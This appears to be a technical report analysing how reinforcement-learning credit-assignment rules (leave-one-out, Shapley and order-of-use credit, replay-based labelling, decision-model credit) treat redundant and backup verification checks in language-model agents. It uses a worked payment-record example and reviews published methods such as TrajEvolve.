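# Does Counterfactual Credit Assignment Train Away Redundant Safety Checks?

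## How reinforcement learning credits steps, and what a redundant check is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions and making it more likely to repeat the choices that led to good scores. Developers use it to improve language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, at mathematics, software repair and the use of tools such as search engines and databases. An attempt at one of these tasks can take dozens of steps, but the score often comes only at the end. The training method then has to work out which steps deserve credit for the score, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961.

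Rereading a result or running a test changes the outcome only if something has gone wrong, and a second check changes it only if the first has also failed. In most attempts, the second check therefore looks like wasted effort. Training that weakens whatever looks like wasted effort could also weaken safeguards. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent ran fewer verification tests later in its training, which is some reason to investigate this possibility.

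### Runs, rewards and advantages

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. A run, also called a trajectory, rollout or episode, is one complete attempt at a task, including all its steps.

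An outcome reward is a score for the end result of a run alone, typically 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. It carries no opinion about how the agent got there. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far such a reward can go. For the model R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded correct final answers, plus a fixed format that put the reasoning between tags, and left the content of the reasoning unscored. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer over training, and the model increasingly verified its work and tried alternative approaches, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Outcome rewards can therefore produce checking as well as remove it. (That accuracy and rechecking rose together doesn't show that each recheck was useful.)

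A raw score of 1 means little on a task that the agent nearly always completes, so training uses the advantage of each step. This is the expected reward after taking the step, minus the expected reward from the same starting point under the policy's usual behaviour. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a coding agent runs a certain test in half of its runs, and succeeds in 80% of runs with the test and 60% of runs without it. Its average success rate is 70%, so running the test has an advantage of 0.1 and skipping it has an advantage of −0.1. If the agent later runs the test in 90% of runs, its average rises to 78% and the advantage of running the test falls to 0.02. The test is still as useful as before, but its advantage has shrunk because advantage compares a step with what the policy already does.

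### GRPO, and why people want finer credit

Nobody knows these expected rewards exactly, so a training method has to estimate them. Older methods often train a second network to predict the reward from each point in a run. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without this network and compares several runs of the same task. For each question the current policy produces a group of G runs, with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of run i is

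$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, the run's own reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread). The training step then raises the probability of the tokens in runs with positive advantage and lowers it in runs with negative advantage. Two further terms limit how far one update can move the policy and hold it near a reference model.

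DeepSeek used groups of 16 runs for R1-Zero. If 12 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If 15 succeed, the one failure gets −3.87 and each success only +0.26. If all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all 16 fail. Such groups are common. In two of the set-ups that Tang, Tao and colleagues tried for training a coding agent, only 46.5% and 39.0% of groups contained both a success and a failure.

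Plain GRPO assigns a run's advantage to every token in it. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes changing this, describes GRPO as giving uniform credit to every step "regardless of its individual contribution to the final outcome". The decisive repair in a run, a pointless second look at a file and a test that caught a bug all receive the same advantage.

Crediting every step with the run's final outcome can still identify the useful steps. Over many runs, a step that raises the success rate turns up more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so training reinforces it on average. A step with no effect turns up equally often in both, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of credit as "unbiased in expectation", but its variance is high, so an agent needs a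 great deal of experience to learn which steps help. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from agents that answer questions by searching: a good query is penalized if the run fails, and a wasted query is rewarded if the run succeeds by luck.

Giving every step the same credit is a bigger problem in longer runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a run of that length fails, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. One way to assign credit more precisely is to score intermediate steps directly. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al.) had already tried this with a separate model that graded each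 reasoning step, which did better than outcome rewards alone on two mathematics benchmarks. Another way is to ask what would have happened without the step.

### What "counterfactual" means here

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a football match. Alice plays badly in a friendly game, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. Ordinary credit assignment would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes, because her team won. Counterfactual credit assignment instead estimates how the match would have gone if Alice had acted differently and everything else, including Megan, had stayed the same. The team would probably have won anyway, so Alice's credit drops to about zero.

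Keeping everything else the same is difficult. An easier procedure is to go back to some point in a run, change the step and let the agent continue afresh. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses this procedure to find which step led an agent to issue a refund by mistake. Shah alters one step, re-executes the rest under the same policy, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This estimates what would happen if the step were changed, not what would have happened in the original run, because the new continuation involves new random choices. Surio and colleagues come closer to estimating the latter by reusing the random numbers behind the original run's later choices. Wrong-sign credit, where a helpful step is penalized or a harmful one rewarded, fell from 21.7% with independent replays to 6.9%. Their method needs tools that return the same result every time, as a search over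 a fixed collection of documents does. An agent that edits live customer records cannot be replayed this way unless its developers can restore the database to its earlier state, and Zhang warns that feeding the old text back to the model does not restore anything outside the model.

The comparison also needs an alternative to the step. Some methods replace the step with another that the policy might have taken, while others delete it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies deletion to teams of models, crediting each agent with the change in the joint result when that agent is removed and the others stay fixed. Deletion is the natural comparison for checks because the realistic alternative is usually to skip the check and continue.

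*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) lists requirements for a causal credit rule, the first of which is that an action that did not cause the outcome gets zero credit. A check that found nothing because the work was already right did not cause that run's success, so it gets zero credit for that run. Two common rules also give it zero. Leave-one-out credit is the reward with a step present minus the reward with only that step removed, and the Shapley value is the step's added value averaged over all orders in which the steps could be combined. The two rules differ when the work contained an error that either of two checks would have caught.

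Training adjusts the policy according to credit accumulated over many runs, including the rare runs in which the check saved the result, so zero credit in most runs does not determine what training will do to the check. Surio and colleagues prove that their paired comparisons, averaged over the possible alternatives and continuations, equal the ordinary advantage, so their counterfactual credit changes how noisy the estimate is without changing its average. Whether the same is true of rules that work by deletion can be calculated.

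### Three things called redundant

People call a step redundant for quite different reasons, and much of the confusion about redundant checks comes from running them together.

Some repeated steps are useless. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, give the example of a household agent that opens a cabinet, makes a detour to the bathroom that achieves nothing, and returns to the cabinet to take out the clothes. Rereading an unchanged file while the first reading is still in view is also useless, as is an empty check, a step that looks like a check but could not detect an error. Removing such steps saves time without losing anything.

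A second check can be redundant because it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose an agent has misunderstood which of two accounts a customer meant. It rereads its plan, finds that the plan matches its understanding, and approves it. A second rereading will approve it again for the same reason. Either rereading alone can catch a careless error, but the second adds little after the first.

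An *independent backup check* matters only when an earlier check has missed an error, and it fails for different reasons than the earlier check. An agent that rereads its plan and later looks up what the database contains has two sources of evidence. The lookup can expose a failed write or a change to the wrong row, which rereading the plan would not reveal.

In a run where nothing went wrong, deleting any one of these doesn't change the result. Wen and colleagues define redundancy in a similar way. A step is redundant if the task still succeeds without it and without any later steps that depended on it. They exempt steps that only gather information, because replaying the environment without them cannot show whether they were needed. Without that exemption, the test would label the trip to the bathroom and the database lookup the same way.

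Safety engineers have long built in the third kind of redundancy on purpose, and they call it defence in depth. The reference account for nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), describes five levels of protection, from preventing abnormal operation to emergency response off the site. If one level fails, the next comes into play. This works only to the extent that the levels fail independently, and a fire or an earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum on small modular reactors, adds that reactors that share a control room or a cooling pool may be more prone to failing together. The 1996 report also says that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant without one of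 them. An operator who judged each level by how often it had prevented an accident would find the later levels nearly worthless, because the earlier ones had stopped most problems first.

### The payment example and the question

One small example serves for the calculations in the rest of the report. An agent changes a customer's payment record, and in 10% of runs it makes an error in doing so. It has two checks available:

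- Check A rereads the planned change before the agent carries it out.
- Check B queries the record afterwards and compares it with the request.

Each check catches 90% of errors. The two are independent, so check B catches 90% of the errors that check A misses. The agent fixes any error that a check catches, and neither check spoils a correct change. A run gets a reward of 1 if the record ends up right and 0 if it doesn't.

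| Checks in the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| One, either A or B | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.999 |

With one check, a tenth of the 10% of errors get through, so 1% of runs end up wrong. The other check catches nine tenths of those. If check B shared all of check A's blind spots, the success rate with both would stay at 0.99. Two checks by the same model probably wouldn't be fully independent, but assuming they are makes the example a clear case of a backup worth having, provided that a wrong payment record does enough harm.

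With that proviso, the question is whether training lowers the frequency of checks that are worth performing in use. Frequency means the share of runs in which the agent performs the check. "In use" means after training, when the agent works on real records and the losses may differ from those in the training reward. A failure in training lowers the agent's reward by one point. In use, a company may have to pay a refund and may lose a customer over a wrong payment record, while an extra query takes a fraction of a second. A check is worth performing if the loss it prevents on average exceeds the cost of performing it. That average is the increase in the success rate from adding the check to the others in place, multiplied by the loss from one failure.

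An agent that stops rereading unchanged files therefore loses nothing of value, even if it makes half as many checks, but one that drops check B when wrong records have serious consequences loses a useful safeguard. The cause can't be inferred from the drop in frequency alone. The credit rule might be responsible, but so might a penalty on extra steps, a shortage of failures in training, or training tasks on which the check never mattered.

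## What leave-one-out and Shapley credit give to a backup check

Before considering costs, rare failures or the choice of tasks, we can calculate exactly how much credit each rule gives checks A and B in the payment example. Let v(S) be the success rate when the agent performs only the checks in the set S. Then v(∅) = 0.90, v({A}) = v({B}) = 0.99 and v({A, B}) = 0.999. Together the checks add 0.099 to the success rate, and the rules differ in how much of this gain they credit to each check.

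If N is the full set of steps, the leave-one-out credit of step i is

$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Checks A and B each get a leave-one-out credit of 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009. The two credits sum to 0.018, less than a fifth of what having both checks adds over having neither.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. For n steps it is

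$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what step i adds to the set S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i. Two checks can come in only two orders. If B comes first, it raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.99, a gain of 0.09. If B comes after A, it adds 0.009. B's credit is the average of the two gains, 0.0495. A gets the same credit, so the two sum to 0.099.

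These orders are hypothetical, since the agent always rereads its plan before it queries the record. A rule that credits each check with what it adds when it is used gives A 0.09 and B 0.009. These credits also sum to the full 0.099, but A gets ten times as much as B because it happens earlier, even though the two checks are equally good.

| Credit rule | Check A | Check B | Sum | A and B if both were perfect |
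|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley | 0.0495 | 0.0495 | 0.099 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| Order of use | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.1 and 0 |

The last column shows the case where each check catches every error. Either check alone brings the success rate to 1, so removing one leaves the rate unchanged. Leave-one-out therefore gives both checks zero credit, although together they prevent every failure. Shapley gives each check half the credit.

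Improving the checks can therefore lower their leave-one-out credit. If each check catches a share c of errors, its leave-one-out credit is 0.1 × c(1 − c), which peaks at c = 0.5. Raising both catch rates from 50% to 99% cuts each check's leave-one-out credit from 0.025 to about 0.001 but raises its Shapley credit from 0.0375 to about 0.05.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in training teams of agents. Their paper, *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a removal formula that replaces one agent's action with a default and measures the change in the team's predicted score. They judged this insufficient because cooperating agents "cannot be treated as independent units", and used Shapley values instead. Shapley values require much more calculation. Ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so their method, like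 most others, samples some of the combinations.

### Which checks get zero, and what a zero is worth

Shapley credit is also counterfactual, but it does not ignore backups. In the payment example, it gives the backup 0.0495, the same as the first check. As long as checks never do harm, a check gets zero Shapley credit only if it adds nothing to any combination of the others. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) call such a contributor a dummy player in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*.

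A useful check can be a dummy player in training. Suppose a check C confirms the currency of a payment, and every training task uses the same currency. C adds nothing to the reward whether the agent has A, B, both or neither, so all three rules give it zero credit. Once real customers pay in several currencies, C might be the most valuable check the agent has. Changing the credit rule wouldn't help, because the training rewards don't reflect C's value.

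Shapley credit can also be too high. Suppose the agent rereads its plan a second time and misses exactly the same errors as the first time. Shapley credit is now 0.0315 for each rereading and 0.036 for the database query. The second rereading adds nothing to the first, yet it gets nearly as much credit as the query because it would have been useful without the first. Leave-one-out credit is zero for both rereadings and 0.009 for the query.

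Leave-one-out is the right number for deciding whether to keep one check while the others stay in place, because it measures how much that check raises the success rate, and that increase has to justify the resources the check uses. Using B's Shapley credit of 0.0495 instead would overstate its value by a factor of 5.5.

Leave-one-out does not, however, identify which check is the backup, since A and B both get 0.009. With perfect checks, both get zero, and the agent can drop either one without harm, but not both. A developer who deleted every step with zero credit would delete both checks at once, and the success rate would fall from 1 to 0.9. With the imperfect checks, the credits add up to 0.018, but deleting both checks loses 0.099, because each credit is correct only while the other check stays. Recalculating after each deletion avoids the mistake, since B's leave-one-out credit rises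 to 0.09 once A is gone.

Failures have the reverse problem, in that blame can be counted twice. If the agent makes an error and skips both checks, either check would probably have saved the run, so each omission seems to deserve nearly all the blame. Shah describes this double counting in failures that require two steps to go wrong. If the replay changes one step and leaves the other wrong, each step looks fully responsible, and the two effects sum to about 2. If the replay also redraws the other step, each can look irrelevant. Shah tested a sampled Shapley estimate on a simulated failure of this kind with a known answer. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to an uninvolved third step. The total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91.

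### Credit in one run and credit on average

The credits so far are averages. In a single run, the outcome is either 1 or 0, and it would still be either 1 or 0 if one check had been removed. The table sorts 1,000 typical runs by whether there was an error and, if so, what each check would have done with it.

| Runs | Situation | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Order of use (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
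| 900 | The agent makes no error | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 81 | Either check would catch the error | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| 9 | Only A would catch it | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 9 | Only B would catch it | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Neither would catch it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **1,000** | **Total credit** | **9, 9** | **49.5, 49.5** | **90, 9** |

Dividing the totals by 1,000 gives the averages calculated earlier. Together the checks save 99 runs, and the rules differ only in how they credit the 81 that either check could have saved. Leave-one-out gives neither check credit for those, which is why its total is so small.

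A run is pivotal for a check if the run's outcome would have changed without that check. B is pivotal in 9 runs per 1,000, so it gets a leave-one-out credit of one in those runs and zero in the other 991. These credits and their average, 0.009, are all correct. But it would be a mistake to infer that B is unnecessary because it made no difference in a particular run, and some methods for turning credits into labels come close to making this mistake.

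The transcripts also can't show which runs are the 81. After A catches an error and the agent fixes it, B finds a correct record, just as it does when the agent made no error. Only replaying the run without A would show whether B would have caught the original error.

B is pivotal so rarely that its average credit is hard to estimate. In a group of 16 runs, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, there is an 87% chance that B is pivotal in none of them. Even with perfect replays, it would take about 440 runs for the estimate of B's credit to be expected to reach two standard errors above zero. Ding, Sun and colleagues raise a similar concern about teams, where an agent whose contribution is hard to estimate can go a long time without sufficient reward. Their method shares half of the team's reward equally and divides only the other half by Shapley value.

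### Overdetermination and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers have argued for decades about cases like the 81 runs, in which an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that David Lewis began from the idea that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Leave-one-out credit uses the same test, and Lewis recognized that it misses some causes. In the standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other holds back but would have fired if the first had not. The first assassin's shot plainly caused the death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because the second assassin would have killed the dictator anyway.

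Lewis called this preemption and distinguished it from symmetrical overdetermination, in which both processes run to completion, as when two bullets strike at once. The 81 runs are closer to preemption because the checks run in sequence, and once A catches the error, B has nothing left to catch. Most people would probably say that A saved the payment, and order-of-use credit also goes to A. That reasonably describes what happened in the run, but it's a poor guide to whether the agent needs a backup, which depends on what would have happened if A had missed the error.

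Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. The degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. An event that isn't a cause at all gets zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1, because changing it alone would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each has responsibility 1/6. And if two children's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, each throw has responsibility 1/2.

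If we treat the two checks like the two rocks, each check gets a responsibility of 1/2 in the 81 runs and 1 in its own 9 pivotal runs. The average is 0.0495, the same as the Shapley value. The two measures don't agree in general. In the 11–0 election, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, for a total of 11/6, while Shapley credit would give each voter 1/11. Chockler and Halpern point out a related weakness in their measure, which gives responsibility 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. They report that Halpern was working on a version based on the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

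The value of 1/2 also depends on how much detail the causal model contains. If the model includes the fact that one rock arrives first, the late throw has responsibility 0. The early throw has 1, or 1/2 if the model doesn't allow the second child's accurate throw to miss. Similarly, a model of the payment runs that includes A repairing the error before B looks can give A full responsibility in the 81 runs and B none. Averaged over all runs, A's responsibility is then 0.09 and B's is 0.009, the same as their order-of-use credits. The theory of causation therefore doesn't settle which division is correct, but it does show that an even split comes from leaving out the timing.

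There is some evidence that people divide responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how participants assigned responsibility. But a division of responsibility that matches human judgement may not make a good training signal.

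*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, applies the responsibility measure to parts of a computer system, where the outcome is that the system meets its specification. A part with responsibility 1 is a single point of failure, so designers who want a fault-tolerant system want every part to have less than that. But a responsibility of 1/100 may mean that the system has far more duplication than it needs. When many parts turn out not to matter individually, Chockler and colleagues suggest that the system may contain redundancy or that the specification may omit something its author wanted. Similarly, a check with zero leave-one-out credit may be a spare, or the training reward may leave out the harm the check prevents.

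### What the credits do to the policy

Training accumulates many small updates, so an unbiased estimate of the advantage (one that is right on average) moves the policy in the same direction as the exact advantage would. Noise makes the path less steady but does not change which policy is best.

For check B this is easy to verify. Suppose the agent always performs A, and performs B in a share q of runs. Performing B then has an advantage of 0.009(1 − q) and skipping it has an advantage of −0.009q. Leave-one-out credit averages 0.009 when the agent performs B and is 0 when it doesn't. Both credits exceed the corresponding advantages by the same amount, 0.009q, and adding the same amount to both options doesn't change which one training favours. With the usual way of turning a model's scores into probabilities, the average push towards B is proportional to

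$$0.009 \times q(1-q)$$

under either measure. This is positive whenever q lies between 0 and 1, so B becomes more frequent. The 991 zeros don't penalize B. They leave the policy where it was, and the 9 pivotal runs push it towards checking.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove a result of this kind for whole runs, using Shapley credit. Their requirement that non-causes get zero credit applies only to steps that make no difference in any combination, so it doesn't rule out credit for backups. They also require every step that did cause the outcome to get some credit. B gets zero in the 900 runs without an error, but it counts as a cause and gets some credit in the 81 runs where it would have mattered if A had been absent.

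To calculate the credits for a run, their method redraws the actions at some of its steps from a comparison policy. It keeps the original luck wherever the situation is unchanged and records how the reward shifts. The Shapley formula then divides the whole difference among the steps. The credits in a run therefore sum to Y − Y′, where Y is the reward the agent actually got and Y′ is the reward in a comparison run with every action redrawn. The proof depends on Y′ being unrelated to the actions that the agent chose:

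$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(Y - Y')\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[Y\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π(x | s) is the probability that the policy takes action x in situation s, and ∇ log π(x | s) is the change to the model that makes the action more likely. The right-hand side is the average update under the ordinary reward. The Y′ term drops out because an agent's probabilities always sum to 1. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, and multiplying these changes by a number unrelated to the choice gives zero on average. If the average updates are the same for every policy, training can settle in the same places, so the best policies are the same too. (The comparison policy has to stay fixed while the method calculates an update. Li, Lee and Bareinboim use the agent's own current policy, and if that moved as well, the average total credit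 would be zero whatever the agent did.)

The argument needs the credits to add up to the reward, apart from Y′. Leave-one-out credits don't, and this can change the best policy:

| Checks performed | Gain in success rate | Total leave-one-out credit | Total Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.099 | 0.018 | 0.099 |

An agent trained to collect as much leave-one-out credit as possible over a run would perform one check and drop the other, because performing the second removes most of the credit for the first. Its success rate would fall from 0.999 to 0.99. The credit rule alone would remove a useful check, even with no penalty for extra steps and plenty of failures to learn from. This happens when the training method adds the credits up as rewards, but leave-one-out is harmless when each credit affects only the decision to perform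 that particular check, as in the calculation for B.

Shapley credit carries the opposite risk, because it can reward B too much. The totals are right, but B's own credit, measured against skipping the checks, is 0.0495, while performing B after A adds only 0.009. The difference arises because performing B also lowers A's credit from 0.09 to 0.0495. A method that updated each decision using only its own credit, ignoring its effect on the others' credit, would push towards B in the right direction but too strongly. Li, Lee and Bareinboim state their equality for updates that pair each action with its own credit, and for any comparison policy. But their proof uses the total credit, and in the payment example, with "skip the check" as the comparison policy, updates based on own credit differ from updates based on the total.

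The choice of comparison policy also affects which steps appear to matter. Li, Lee and Bareinboim show this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the comparison is random behaviour, nearly every step gets similar credit. When it is a policy that heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get about zero, and the credit goes to fetching the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the comparison policy would not have made. When the comparison is the agent's own policy, an action that the agent always takes gets zero, because redrawing the action produces the same one. A check that the agent always runs therefore gets no credit, even if it prevents many failures. Its advantage is also zero for the same reason, and neither value trains the agent to stop running it.

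Keeping the best policy the same doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it quickly. In a 100-step task with noisy rewards, Li, Lee and Bareinboim's method succeeded more often than every alternative they tried, but several alternatives did as well or better without the noise. In a second task, where one wrong action ends the run, it kept working on longer chains of actions than the other methods did, though its performance eventually declined too. Redrawing several actions at random nearly always broke the chain, so most comparison runs returned nothing and the estimates became noisy. Both tasks are small and artificial, and a language-model agent's run is far harder to replay.

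The theorem also doesn't protect the backup check when policies tie for best. With two perfect checks, an agent that performs A, B or both always succeeds, so the theorem preserves all three policies without favouring the one that performs both. While the agent always performs A, the reward doesn't affect how often it performs B, so that frequency can drift as training changes other parts of the model's behaviour. The drift is limited. If the agent performs A in only a share p of runs, performing B adds 0.1(1 − p) to the success rate, so training starts to strengthen B again before both checks can disappear. But even a very small penalty on steps would break the tie in favour of performing only one check.

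## How credit methods for language-model agents treat redundant steps

The credits calculated for checks A and B were exact, but a real training method has to estimate credit from runs. Some methods for language-model agents delete a step and replay the rest of the run, one has another model judge whether the step helped, and others replace the step with a different one and let the agent continue. Several then turn the estimate into a label, a penalty or an average across agents, which can do damage even when the estimate is correct.

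### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

TrajEvolve, the method of Wen and colleagues, starts from a successful run and looks for steps that the agent could have left out. It replays the recorded actions in the environment without calling the language model again, so the environment has to respond to the same actions in the same way every time. The algorithm goes through the run from the first step to the last and keeps a list of the steps it has found redundant so far. For each step that isn't yet on the list, it does the following:

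1. Find the later steps that depend on this one, meaning recorded actions that become impossible without it. An agent can't open a drawer that it never walked to, for example.
2. Replay the run without this step, its dependents and everything already on the list.
3. If the task still succeeds, label the step and its dependents redundant and add them to the list. If the task fails, label the step necessary.

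Wen and colleagues show the labels for a run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It walks to a drawer, opens it and finds nothing, then walks to a second drawer, opens it and finds a spoon. It sees a knife on the countertop, takes it, walks to the sink, cleans the knife, walks to the side table and puts the knife down. Without the walk to the first drawer, the agent can't open that drawer but still completes the task, so the walk and the opening are both redundant. The two steps for the second drawer are redundant for the same reason. The other six steps are necessary.

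These labels are right in hindsight, but the agent didn't know where the knife was when it opened the drawers. The replay goes straight to the countertop only because it follows the recording. Opening an empty drawer is like running a check that finds no error, since both rule something out and both look pointless once the answer is known.

The growing list matters when two steps are interchangeable. Suppose an agent saves a file twice, and one save is enough. Deleting the first save does no harm, so it goes on the list. The algorithm then tries deleting the second save as well. The task fails, so the second save counts as necessary. TrajEvolve therefore keeps the last of several interchangeable steps and avoids the mistake of deleting two perfect checks at once.

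In the payment example, suppose each check is a single command that compares the record with the request and repairs any difference. In the 81 runs per 1,000 where either command would have repaired the error, the algorithm labels the first command redundant and the second necessary. Over all 1,000 runs, it labels the first command necessary in 9 and the second in 90. Order-of-use credit instead gave 90 to the first check and 9 to the second. Under both methods, the credit totals 99, the number of runs the two checks save together.

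Most checks, though, only read something, and the agent makes the repair in a separate step. In each of the 9 runs where only check B finds the error, a replay that leaves out check B's database query but keeps the recorded repair still produces a correct record. The query then looks redundant, even though the run would have failed without it. The exemption for steps that only gather information avoids this mistake by labelling all such steps necessary.

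### What the labels do in training

TrajEvolve uses the labels in three ways. The first is a penalty on successful runs:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha\rho$$

R is the original reward, ρ is the share of the run's steps that are redundant, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the ALFWorld experiments, the reward for success is 10 and α is 1, so a successful run in which a tenth of the steps are redundant gets 9.9. TrajEvolve also adds 0.5 to the advantage of each necessary step. Every five iterations, it deletes the redundant steps from some successful runs, re-executes the shortened versions and trains the agent on them.

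Shortened runs are constructed because agents rarely produce them unaided. If each of 30 steps has a 10% chance of being redundant, only about 4% of runs contain no redundant step. Wen and colleagues found that removing the run-editing component reduced success more than removing the step credit did.

These rules favour read-only checks, whether or not the checks are useful. Such a check receives the same 0.5 as the step that solves the task, and the editing leaves it in. It also dilutes the penalty. For example, adding ten lookups to a ten-step run with two redundant steps lowers ρ from 0.2 to 0.1.

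A check that also changes something has no such protection. Suppose a ten-step run contains the two repairing commands and eight necessary steps. Adding the second command raises the expected reward by 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 and the expected penalty by 0.0899, so the two effects almost cancel if we ignore the bonus. In a shorter run the penalty would outweigh the benefit, because one redundant step would be a larger share of the run. The edited runs further encourage the agent to omit the command by giving it examples of success without it.

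None of this reduced success on the tasks Wen and colleagues tried. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.2% on ALFWorld, against 78.1% for plain GRPO, and 71.9% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, against 58.3%. Successful runs were also shorter, averaging 7.91 steps instead of 11.26 on ALFWorld and 5.15 instead of 12.61 on WebShop. But a backup check has little chance to matter in these tasks. The knife run, for instance, ends as soon as the knife reaches the side table, so the agent cannot verify its result.

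ScienceWorld, a text simulation of laboratory experiments, is a harder case because agents there spend many steps looking at objects, reading instructions and taking temperatures. Wen and colleagues sorted the steps by their verbs, kept every information-gathering step and tested only the others for redundancy. Their method still outperformed GRPO, with success rates of 95.31% against 92.19% on task variants seen in training and 89.06% against 86.72% on unseen variants. These results don't show whether the method would find the measurements redundant, because it never tests them.

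Sorting actions by verb is also only a rough guide to their purpose. Opening a drawer changes the environment, so it isn't exempt, even if the agent does it just to look inside. A coding agent's test command could be classified either way, since it gathers information but often writes files too.

### Asking a model whether a step made progress

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, skip deletion and replay altogether. They use a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and ask it about every step in a run: considering the task and everything earlier in the log, did this step make progress? The credit for the step is

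$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where p is the probability of a yes, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all steps in the group's runs. The training method multiplies this credit by a weight, 1 on ALFWorld, and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage. A step that scores below average therefore becomes less likely, other things being equal.

Under the ALFWorld question, the decision model was to answer yes for useful new moves, such as opening a place that might hold a needed object, and no for repeats, actions that did nothing and anything else that brought the task no closer to completion. With credit assigned this way, the share of steps spent looking around, listing the inventory or examining objects fell from 23% to 3%. In one training run, the agents took 1,359 such steps out of 5,819 in the first iteration and 6 out of 5,581 in the seventeenth.

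Overall success was higher with the credit added to GRPO. It was 90.0% in rooms seen in training, compared with 66.3% for GRPO alone, and 92.9% in unseen rooms, compared with 63.7%. Listing their inventory might have helped the agents, because their prompts contained only the last two steps of history, but they did better when they rarely did so. The one large drop came when Fan and colleagues added the credit to GiGPO, a method that already compares steps taken from the same situation. Success on two-object tasks in seen rooms fell from 81.1% to 67.8%. This could be chance, because the standard deviation between training runs on those tasks was 12.7 points.

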